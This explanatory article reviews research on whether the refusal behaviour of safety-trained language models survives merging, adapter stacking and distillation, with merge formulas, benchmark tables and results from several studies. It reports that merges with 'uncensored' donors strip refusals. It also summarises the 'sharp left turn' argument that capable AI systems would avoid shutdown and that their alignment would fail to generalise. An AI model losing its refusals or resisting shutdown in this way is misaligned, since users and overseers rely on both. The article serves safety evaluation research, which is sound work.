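# Adding capability to safety-trained language models by merging, stacking and distillation: does the safety behaviour survive?

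## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Engineers can give a language model a new skill without repeating its original training. They can combine its weights with those of a more skilled model, attach new parts to it, or train it on a stronger model's outputs. These methods are common and take relatively little compute. They usually include no new safety training, so if the model used to decline harmful requests, someone has to check afterwards whether it still does.

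Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) made that check in *LED-Merging*, using a chat model and a mathematics model. The chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, declines most harmful requests. The mathematics model, MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus, derives from the same starting model. It does much better than the chat model on MATH (competition problems) but no better on GSM8K (school word problems). The researchers merged the two using four existing methods and tested each merged model on the same list of harmful requests. They repeated this with Mistral-7B-Instruct and the mathematics model MetaMath-Mistral-7B.

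| Model | Harmful requests complied with | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.5% | 81% | 25% |
| MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus | 42% | 79% | 37% |
| Their blends | 26.5–36% | 55–60% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.75% | 50% | 10% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 46% | 75% | 27% |
| Their blends | 55.75–63.75% | 59–64% | 14–16% |

(The ranges leave out two failures. One Llama blend gave no mathematics answers that could count, and one Mistral blend stopped following instructions.)

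Every Llama blend complied with more harmful requests than the chat model had, but the blends also got worse at mathematics, scoring below both parent models on both tests. A blend that damages a model's abilities generally may well damage its refusals too, so this is weak evidence that the mathematics in particular caused the extra compliance. The Mistral blends did gain mathematical skill, but their chat model had already complied with more than half of the harmful requests, so there was little safety behaviour to lose.

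Results differed for other models. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a harmless mathematics skill to three chat models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests from a fixed list at least as often as before, though the apparent improvement was mostly a quirk of scoring. A Mistral model complied with 48% of the list before the skill was added and more than 50% afterwards.

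### Weights, training and refusal

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It does this using a large set of numbers called weights. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion of them. The model's grammar, its arithmetic and its habit of declining certain requests all depend on these same weights. It has no separate list of forbidden topics, so a change meant to improve its mathematics can also change what it refuses.

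Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them using a very large amount of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not consistently answer questions, let alone decline them. Given a request for something dangerous, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in a web forum.

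Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples than pretraining uses. Fine-tuning on conversations and instructions produces a chat model (the "Instruct" in the names above), and fine-tuning on worked solutions produces a mathematics specialist. A chat model and a specialist are often fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

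Safety training is fine-tuning meant to teach a model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developers intend. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In some variants, another AI model makes the comparisons, or the developer trains the model directly on the comparisons without first building a separate scoring model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

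Refusal is only one part of alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues what its developers want it to pursue. Alignment also includes honesty and a willingness to accept correction. Experimenters mostly measure refusal because it is easy to count, but a model that keeps all its refusals could still have changed in ways that refusal tests would not detect.

The recipient is the safety-trained model that gains a skill, and the donor is the model or part that supplies the skill. A composition is any operation that builds one system out of the two.

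### How researchers score safety

The standard test has three ingredients: a fixed set of harmful requests, the model's answer to each, and a judge that decides whether the answer complied. HarmBench, which supplied the list in the Llama and Mistral tests above, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone. They range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and the reproduction of copyrighted work. The share of requests with which a model complies is its harmful response rate. Many papers call the same number the attack success rate, even where nobody attacks anything and the experimenter simply asks. For a fixed list of N requests, the definition that Mazeika and colleagues give comes down to

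harmful response rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a request, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, yᵢ is the harmful behaviour in question, and c is the judge's verdict: 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour, 0 if it doesn't.

Most of the difficulty is in c. Earlier work often searched answers for stock refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with such methods, the permitted length of an answer alone could shift the score by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and used a classifier, a model trained to give the verdict. They also tested candidate classifiers on difficult cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then does what the user asked.

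Judges still disagree. Ma, Shi and colleagues used two and counted an answer as harmful only when both judges labelled it harmful. This joint verdict matched their own hand labels on 84 of 100 answers. One of the two judges, Llama Guard 3, gave harmful response rates 10 to 40 points higher when used alone. A rate of 20% in one paper and 30% in another may therefore differ only because the papers used different judges. Comparisons between a recipient and its composition are trustworthy when they come from a single study that uses the same requests and scoring for both.

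A low rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called exaggerated refusal, and it needs a separate test. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In response to a safe prompt about where to buy a can of coke, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 said that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. Under its original standing instructions, that model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, for instance by objecting before answering. An early Mistral chat model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

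AI developers now report the two scores separately. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the safety report for Claude Opus 4.1, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that break the company's rules, up from 97.27% for the previous model, and a separate refusal rate for benign requests. The two scores don't always improve together. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors.

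Evaluating a composed model requires a third number, its score on ordinary tasks. A botched combination can leave a model too damaged to do any task, including harmful ones, so Ma, Shi and colleagues report a capability score beside every safety score.

### The "sharp left turn"

Anyone who downloads a combined model has a practical reason to care about these scores. The scores also bear on a wider argument about what happens to an AI system's alignment when its abilities grow quickly. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects that some AI system will eventually start working well far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He predicts that its alignment will then prove shallow and fail to carry over. He called this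 moment a "sharp left turn". The idea was already in circulation. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, quotes a similar statement from *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Soares argues partly from human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only to pass on their genes, by giving them appetites for food and sex that served that purpose well enough at the time. When humans became intelligent enough to understand the purpose, they didn't adopt it, and instead invented condoms.

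He also proposes a mechanism. Learning systems tend to converge on the same ways of thinking accurately and planning well, because these work everywhere and many kinds of training teach them. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, which works against any training to accept shutdown.

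*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates the asymmetry with two examples. If training leaves a model with the false habit of expecting logarithms to begin with the digit 2, a calculation will eventually fail, and a competent model will trace the error and drop the habit. If training instead leaves the model with a slight wish to make people dependent on it, no failed calculation will expose the wish. The model may still notice the wish, but can judge it only by the values it already has.

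In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) expects alignment to hold up better than capabilities in new situations, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Millidge also argues that language models learn to understand human values in pretraining with almost no extra effort, because people write about their values so much.

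Millidge and Soares are partly addressing different questions. Millidge's evidence is mostly about whether a system can tell good outcomes from bad ones. Soares doubts that the system will act on that distinction, and he said in advance that good scores on moral questions would not reassure him. Refusal tests at least measure what a model does, which matters because it can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it.

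Direct evidence on how far trained alignment generalizes is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI made a difference on tests close to the training material, but the difference faded on more realistic tests. In other work, OpenAI found signs that reinforcement learning on beneficial behaviour in realistic settings can make alignment more robust. In both studies, OpenAI varied the alignment training and measured how far its effects spread. Soares's prediction is instead about what happens when the safety training stays the same and competence grows.

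### Why experimenters turn to composition

Composition comes closer to that arrangement. The experimenter takes a recipient whose safety training is finished, adds competence in a single step, and tests refusals before and after. With no new safety training in between, any change in refusals has to come from the donor or from the act of combining. (In some kinds of composition the weights that produced the refusals do move. What stays fixed is the training the recipient has had.)

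Merging also needs no training data or training run, only the weights of both models, and Ma, Shi and colleagues describe it as nearly free. They report tens of thousands of merged models on public sharing sites, so the experiments are relevant to systems that people already use. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call transferring clinical expertise without compromising safety guardrails an open challenge in medicine, where a merged model might advise patients.

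Because the experiments require access to a model's weights, most use models with public weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters (another word for weights). The strongest commercial systems cannot be tested this way. The gains are also modest. A Mistral model that improves from 50% to about 60% on school word problems is still far from mastering bioengineering. It is an open question whether such a gain can stand in for a capability jump, meaning a large and sudden gain in competence with no matching safety training.

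Compositions fall into three families. Merging arithmetically combines the weights of related models into a single model, normally of the same size. Attaching parts leaves most or all of the recipient's original weights unchanged and adds new components, such as a small set of extra trained weights (an adapter), new layers, or an encoder that lets a text model take in images. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher, so the recipient gains the skill through further training instead of through the donor's weights.

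## How two models' weights are merged

To merge two models, an engineer computes one new weight from each pair of matching weights. The models need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The calculation runs on ordinary processors, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than either original. The main choice is the rule for combining each pair, and the common rules differ considerably in how they treat a safety-trained model's weights.

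### Task vectors

Most rules work on the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_start

Adding a donor's task vector to a safety-trained recipient gives

θ_merged = θ_recipient + λτ

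The merge coefficient λ sets how much of the change to add to the recipient model, which stays as it was at λ = 0. Experimenters usually try several values and keep the one whose merged model scores best on held-out questions. If those questions test only the new skill, λ is chosen without checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Task vectors can change a model's behaviour as well as its skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. In image classifiers, they found that the vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so moving the weights along one barely moved them along another. A model with two of these vectors added kept, on average,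 98.9% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned on each task. The vectors for safety training and mathematics in a language model may not be as independent.

### Sibling donors and descendant donors

The formula doesn't specify which model θ_start is, and papers often omit this too. A donor can be a sibling of the recipient, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, or a descendant, made by fine-tuning the finished recipient further.

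If the donor is a sibling, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the safety-trained model, its task vector is τ = θ_donor − θ_pretrained. At λ = 1, the merged model is the pretrained model plus the full task vectors of both the donor and the safety-trained model, a combination that no training run produced.

With a descendant donor, τ = θ_donor − θ_recipient, and substituting this into the merge formula gives

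θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_recipient + λθ_donor

At λ = 1 the merge returns the donor unchanged, so any loss of refusals comes from the donor's own fine-tuning. Smaller values of λ give points on the straight line between the two models' weights, so merging a fine-tuned model back into its parent partly undoes the fine-tuning. At high λ, a safety score for such a merge mostly measures the effect of the fine-tuning.

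How well the skills combine also depends on which model the donors were fine-tuned from. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges of Google's PaLM 2 models, with 1 to 64 billion parameters. Specialist donors fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned model consistently merged better than those fine-tuned from the pretrained one.

### The common rules

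Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the two models:

θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

With α = ½, the merged weights are the plain average of the two models' weights. For two siblings, this average equals the pretrained weights plus half of each task vector. Averaging therefore halves every weight change found in only one parent, including changes that make the recipient refuse requests.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), which uses SLERP to combine versions of a search-ranking model, gives the formula as

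θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

where t runs from 0 to 1 and Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights, treated as vectors. The arc avoids a defect of straight lines. If two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, their average is close to zero, and SLERP keeps its length. When they are almost parallel the two methods nearly coincide, and the procedure in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) then switches to the linear formula. Siblings usually are almost parallel, because fine-tuning moves the weights so little. SLERP handles two models at a time, so anyone with more must fold them in one after another.

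Task arithmetic adds task vectors. In its usual form it starts from the pretrained model and applies one coefficient to all of them:

θ_merged = θ_pretrained + λ(τ_safety + τ_skill)

This differs from adding the skill vector to the finished recipient, although papers use the same name for both. Scaling both vectors by a λ below 1 weakens the safety training along with the skill, and λ = ½ gives the plain average again. Adding only the skill vector to the recipient leaves τ_safety at full strength.

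Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, argued that averaging loses information in two ways. An important change in one model gets diluted by an unimportant change in the other, and changes in opposite directions cancel. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 20% in their default recipe) and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the surviving changes. If the sum is positive, the positive direction wins.
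3. Average the changes that agree with the elected sign, ignoring the others and ignoring zeros.

The engineer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the pretrained model. With a descendant donor there is only one task vector, so there are no sign conflicts to resolve. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) skips the sign election for this reason. *SimMerge* (2026) uses a "TIES-style" variant that compares the signs of the weights themselves. Small changes seldom flip those signs, so this variant will find fewer conflicts between siblings.

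DARE, for "drop and rescale", prepares a task vector before one of the other rules combines it. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete each change at random with probability p and divide the survivors by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, nine changes in ten disappear and the remaining ones grow tenfold. The expected value of each change stays the same:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × τ/(1 − p) = τ

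Each unit in a network sums over many weights, so the random errors largely cancel. The largest of three mathematics models, with 70 billion parameters, still performed well after losing 99% of its changes, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did not.

*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains why random deletion does less damage than trimming. To a first approximation, an edit changes the model's error by the sum, over all weights, of the change to each weight times its gradient (how steeply the error changes with that weight). Under DARE, the contributions from the deleted and enlarged changes roughly cancel. Trimming by size lacks this cancellation, and in practice it tends to raise the error.

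Tang and colleagues also shrank a random share of the weight changes in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reversed their signs, and enlarged the rest to compensate. The model performed about as well as before, which counts against the idea behind TIES that the sign of each change matters a great deal.

### A three-weight example

Suppose a model has only three weights, and the first controls refusal. The weights are (0, 0, 0) in the pretrained model, (0.4, −0.2, 0) in the safety-trained recipient and (−0.1, 0.6, 0.5) in a skilled sibling.

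| Rule | Merged weights | Refusal weight kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (0.15, 0.2, 0.25) | 37.5% |
| Skill vector added to the recipient, λ = 0.6 | (0.34, 0.16, 0.3) | 85% |
| TIES without trimming, λ = 1 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 100% |

Averaging weakens refusal most, because it halves the 0.4 and then subtracts a little for the skilled model's opposing change. Adding the skill vector subtracts only 0.6 × 0.1. Under TIES, the two changes to the first weight sum to 0.3, which is positive, so the method discards the −0.1. For the third weight, it leaves out the recipient's zero and keeps the full 0.5.

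TIES does well here only because safety training made the larger change to the first weight. If refusal depended instead on the second weight, which safety training changed by −0.2, all three rules would reverse the sign of that change, and TIES would go furthest, to 0.6. TIES always discards a safety change that is smaller than the skill's opposing change to the same weight.

Applying DARE to the skill vector with p = 0.5 and then adding the vector at λ = 0.6 leaves the refusal weight at either 0.4 or 0.28, depending on which entries DARE randomly drops. The average is 0.34, the same as without DARE. SLERP at the halfway point gives roughly (0.29, 0.38, 0.48). This looks much gentler than averaging only because the two toy models start from zero, which puts them 117 degrees apart.

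The percentages in the table describe a weight, and behaviour does not necessarily fade in proportion to it. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured this with adapters that cause a chat model to give misaligned answers to general questions. They mixed one such adapter for Qwen2.5-14B with a harmless adapter of matched size. When the first adapter made up 70% of the mix, 37% of the misaligned behaviour remained. In an equal mix, 1% remained. When they mixed the first adapter equally with another that produced the same behaviour, 95% remained.

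That experiment tested a harmful behaviour, and refusal may be more or less robust. If refusal follows the same pattern, a merge that halves the safety vector could remove far more than half of the refusals, and it would matter a good deal whether the donor model also refuses.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging two models' weights makes sense only if weights in the same position do the same job in both models. The order of units within a network layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* puts the number of equivalent arrangements at (n!)^L for a simple network with L hidden layers of n units each. Two models trained separately from random weights will almost certainly end up with different arrangements, so averaging them blends unrelated units.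 Fine-tuning largely preserves the arrangement it starts from, so models fine-tuned from the same base have matching units.

Distance matters too. The same survey gives a bound for two trained models from the same starting point:

error of the average − average of the two errors ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

where K measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change, and the last term is the squared distance between the models. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage that the bound permits. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay close together and usually have a straight path between them along which the error never rises much. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity.

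Sharing an ancestor may not help two models merge if that ancestor is too far back. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 further trained on 500 billion tokens of code-related data. When Yu and colleagues computed WizardCoder's task vector from Llama 2, many of the changes exceeded 0.01, whereas the changes from Code Llama were usually within 0.0002. Dropping just 10% of the changes in the Llama 2 vector cut the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63% to zero.

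Merges fail outright often enough that researchers try to predict which ones will. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) classed 7 of 22 merging set-ups as destructive and the rest as harmless. A simple threshold score was right in 12 of the 14 cases predicted in advance.

### How much skill a merge delivers

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata ran the broadest test of merging on language models in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (2025). For each of four Llama and Qwen3 chat models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected twelve public fine-tuned models, most of them descended from it. They merged these in groups of two to twelve and scored the merged models on 16 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

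Besides task arithmetic and TIES, the study covers four newer methods. Model Stock moves from the starting model towards the average of the fine-tuned versions, and moves less when those versions differ more. The other three work on the main directions of change within each weight matrix. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions and makes them orthogonal, Iso-C gives all directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak ones. The table shows each method's average change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points, and the share of its merges that beat the starting model.

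| Method | Two versions merged | Twelve versions merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| TIES | −0.63 (31%) | −4.32 (0%) |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −5.36 (0%) |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 (23%) | +1.07 (100%) |

Even the best result is a gain of about one point. The donors had few improvements to contribute, since only a quarter of them beat their starting model on these tests, which didn't target each donor's speciality. The study also didn't measure safety. None of its 16 tests measures refusal, although each pool of twelve included at least one "abliterated" model, whose refusals had been deliberately removed.

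Hitit and colleagues attribute the failure of TIES to how far it moved the weights. Its merges were much further from the starting model than those of task arithmetic, which in effect averages the changes. This may be because TIES ignores zeros and opposing changes, which in the three-weight example makes its merged vector about two and a half times as long as the plain average. TIES had done better on older, smaller models. On T5-Large, Yadav and colleagues reported an average score of 74.4 for TIES and 59.6 for averaging, though separate specialist models scored 88.8.

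Merging real specialists adds more capability. Yu and colleagues merged WizardLM-13B, which follows instructions well but solves only 2% of the school word problems in GSM8K, with WizardMath-13B, a related maths model that solves 64%. Task arithmetic produced a model that solved 66% and followed instructions as well as WizardLM-13B, although its programming score was 29%, down from WizardLM-13B's 37%. Merging the same pair with TIES produced a model that solved only 16% of the GSM8K problems. Adding DARE hardly changed the task arithmetic result but raised the TIES result to 36%.

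In *FusionEval*, a larger and more recent comparison, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five specialists from the same pretrained Qwen3 model, one each for mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use, and merged all five. The table shows how uneven the transfer was for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Specialist | Task arithmetic | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
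| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 67.9 | 68.1 | 39.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | 47.3 | 56.6 | 41.2 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 84.6 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 67.5 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Task arithmetic preserved mathematical ability and beat the programming specialist, but the tool-use score fell by more than half. The merge probably lost nearly everything the tool-use specialist had learned, because in the 4-billion-parameter version the specialists in other fields scored about 30 on the same test without any tool-use training. Three of the five specialists had practised long step-by-step reasoning, and only one had practised tool use. This matches what Zhou and Rodolà saw with adapters, where behaviour survived if both parents shared it and faded if only one had it. Refusal, like tool use here, is a behaviour that only one parent has when a safety-trained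 model is merged with a donor that never had safety training.

Merged models usually don't outperform the models they are made from. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematics and programming versions. The best merges mostly scored between their two parent models, but on hard mathematics they scored below both. SLERP did best, while TIES, with or without DARE, did worst. The choice of merging method may matter less in bigger models, since in the PaLM 2 experiments the methods behaved very similarly at large sizes.

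Merging also seems unable to produce some abilities. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An adapter trained on two kinds of question at once extracted a secret word from the other model in 23.7% of cases, without having been trained to do so. Adapters trained on only one kind succeeded in at most 9.5% of cases, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. A weighted merge can only combine the weight changes already in its parents, and no combination of these two could produce most of the jointly trained adapter's changes.

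There are exceptions. *Model Merging* (2026) used an automated search over merges to combine Italian, English, German and Dutch models into one that beat each of them on a science test, by up to 19%. *Luth* (2025) fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on French, which slightly lowered their English scores. Merging then restored the English scores and improved the overall results in both languages. In both cases, the parent models had similar abilities in different languages, which is quite different from adding a skill that the recipient lacks.

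Average scores can also hide damage. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found that some merges of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters produced stretches of degenerate text even when their overall performance appeared to improve.

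## What merging a skill into a safety-trained model does to its refusals

Engineers developed the common merging rules to preserve skills, and they usually choose between merged models by comparing skill scores. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to measure how this practice affects refusals. The researchers merged MAmmoTH2-7B, a science and mathematics specialist, into Mistral-7B-Instruct, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical specialist, into Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

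The researchers gave every model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label each answer safe or unsafe. Their alignment score is the percentage of safe answers, in effect 100 minus the harmful response rate. The table shows this score and accuracy in the donor's field for merges made with TIES.

| Model | Mistral pair: alignment | Mistral pair: science accuracy | Llama pair: alignment | Llama pair: biology accuracy |
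|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist alone | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Merge, settings tuned by hand | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| Merge, automated search on domain data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Merge, automated search on domain and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

For the hand-tuned merges, the researchers tried nine combinations of merge coefficient and trimming level and kept the one with the best domain accuracy, regardless of alignment. The scores of 72.7 and 89.3 therefore show the result of tuning only for skill, and some of the discarded merges may have been safer.

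The automated search creates a batch of merges with different coefficients, scores them, and samples the next batch from around the best one. It repeats this 100 times. The score measures how well a merged model reproduces a set of target answers. For the domain data, the specialist wrote about a thousand questions in its own field and answered them. For the safety data, an uncensored model wrote a thousand unsafe questions, and the researchers used the parent models' refusals as the target answers. With both sets, the search minimised

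L = L_safety + α × L_domain

where each L measures how improbable the merged model finds the target answers in that set. The researchers set α to 0.3. Raising it to 1 in the Llama pair lowered the alignment score to 88.9 without improving accuracy.

The two automated searches differ only in their data, so comparing them is the fairest test of what the refusals contributed. Adding the refusals raised the alignment score by about 16 points in both pairs and slightly raised domain accuracy. Coefficients that worked well for both alignment and domain accuracy therefore existed, but the search that used only domain questions missed them. This was partly because those questions were synthetic. Replacing them with questions from existing biomedical tests raised the domain-only Llama merge's alignment score from 79.8 to 89.7.

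The less safe donor did not do more damage, despite the paper's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. OpenBioLLM had the lowest alignment score of the four models, yet its hand-tuned merge scored 89.3, far above the midpoint between its parents (73). The hand-tuned Mistral merge scored 72.7, below its own midpoint of 78. Even with the search that included refusals, the Mistral merge scored 13 points below the chat model.

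A merged model can also be less safe than any of its parents. Hammoud and colleagues added a third model, WizardMath, to the Mistral pair and tuned the merge on domain data alone. It scored 49.1 on safety, while its three parents scored between 65.0 and 91.6. They also tested a publicly shared merge with more than 3,000 downloads. It scored 53.0, while its seven parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0. This second merge also brought no consistent gain in performance.

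*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) reports a better outcome from a similar merge. Its method, MergeAlign, aims to make a domain-expert model safer by mixing in the task vector of a general chat model from the same family. The merged medical and finance models scored about as well on safety tests as a strongly aligned model, and they kept their expertise. Most people who merge models instead want to add expertise to a model that is already safe.

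### A harmless donor and an uncensored one

MAmmoTH2 and OpenBioLLM were both more skilled and less safe than their recipients, so a merge with either can't show whether the new skill or the donor's weak refusals made the merged model less safe. In 2026, Ma, Shi and colleagues tested these two possible causes separately, using two donors for each of three chat models. One was a mathematics adapter that they trained on the chat model itself with harmless problems. The other was a public "uncensored" version of the chat model, from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals.

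They merged each donor into its recipient with four methods (linear merging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES) at five coefficients, then tested each of the 120 merged models on 400 HarmBench requests. The table shows harmful response rates for task arithmetic at three of the coefficients.

| Recipient | Alone | Maths, λ = 0.2 | Maths, λ = 0.6 | Maths, λ = 1 | Uncensored, λ = 0.2 | Uncensored, λ = 0.6 | Uncensored, λ = 1 |
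|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

Merging in a mathematics skill never raised the harmful response rate of Qwen or Llama. Averaged over the four methods, the rate fell as low as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. A harmless skill should not make a model refuse more. The researchers traced most of the fall to requests for copyrighted text, where their two judges counted many answers as harmful. HarmBench's own check, which looks for verbatim reproduction, flagged none of the answers the researchers re-examined. The chat models' starting rates were therefore probably too high, and the results show only that adding mathematics did no visible harm.

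The uncensored donors steadily raised the rate, to an average of 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. Each donor is derived from its recipient, so the merge at λ = 1 is essentially the uncensored model, and the intermediate coefficients are more informative. At λ = 0.2, merging barely changed Llama's rate but raised Qwen's by seven points.

For Mistral, by contrast, both donors raised the rate to about 65%, and at λ = 0.6 the harmless mathematics donor raised it more than the uncensored one did. Ma, Shi and colleagues conclude that weak safety training wears away under any merge. This loss may not require merging, because at λ = 1 the Mistral mathematics merge is the same as Mistral after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics.

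The merging method hardly mattered. For a given donor and coefficient, the four methods gave harmful response rates within 3.5 points of each other. This may not hold for sibling donors, because these merges added only one task vector, and the methods differ much less in that case.

### Diluting the safety training

Merging could also weaken refusals by diluting safety-trained weights with weights that have had no safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) showed this effect without a skilled donor by merging instruction-tuned models with the pretrained versions of the same models.

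The merges were meant to reduce overconfidence. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, instruction tuning raised the average confidence of Gemma-3 models from about 40% to over 90%. The 12-billion-parameter model became no more accurate, and still answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Blending some of the pretrained weights back in brought the models' confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

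The researchers also checked safety with ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which a higher score is safer. The table shows the results beside Gemma's instruction-following score.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B: following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
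| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0% (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |

When pretrained weights made up only 10% of the merge, Gemma lost about two-thirds of its advantage over the pretrained model on ToxiGen, and Qwen lost all of its advantage. Gemma still followed instructions almost as well as before, so an engineer who tested only instruction following would have missed the loss.

Choosing the blend by accuracy would have been worse still. Gemma scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with 40% instruction-tuned weights. It got 44.3% of the questions right, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. At that blend, its ToxiGen score was within a tenth of a point of the pretrained model's.

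ToxiGen does not test refusal, and its scores may exaggerate how sudden the change was. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 as a pretrained model and in three different merges, which suggests that the test has a floor below which it cannot measure differences. Hu and colleagues also ran WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the scores moved by only a few points across the whole range. This result is weak evidence about refusals, because a model can keep such knowledge while becoming more likely to share it.

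Hu and colleagues argue that these merges add no new risk, because the pretrained models are already public and a merge is at least as safe as its pretrained parent. Their Qwen results don't quite support the second reason, since every merge scored slightly lower on ToxiGen than the pretrained model. Comparing a merge with its pretrained parent is also of little use to someone who downloads a merged chat model and expects it to behave like the original chat model.

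### Refusal as one of the merged skills

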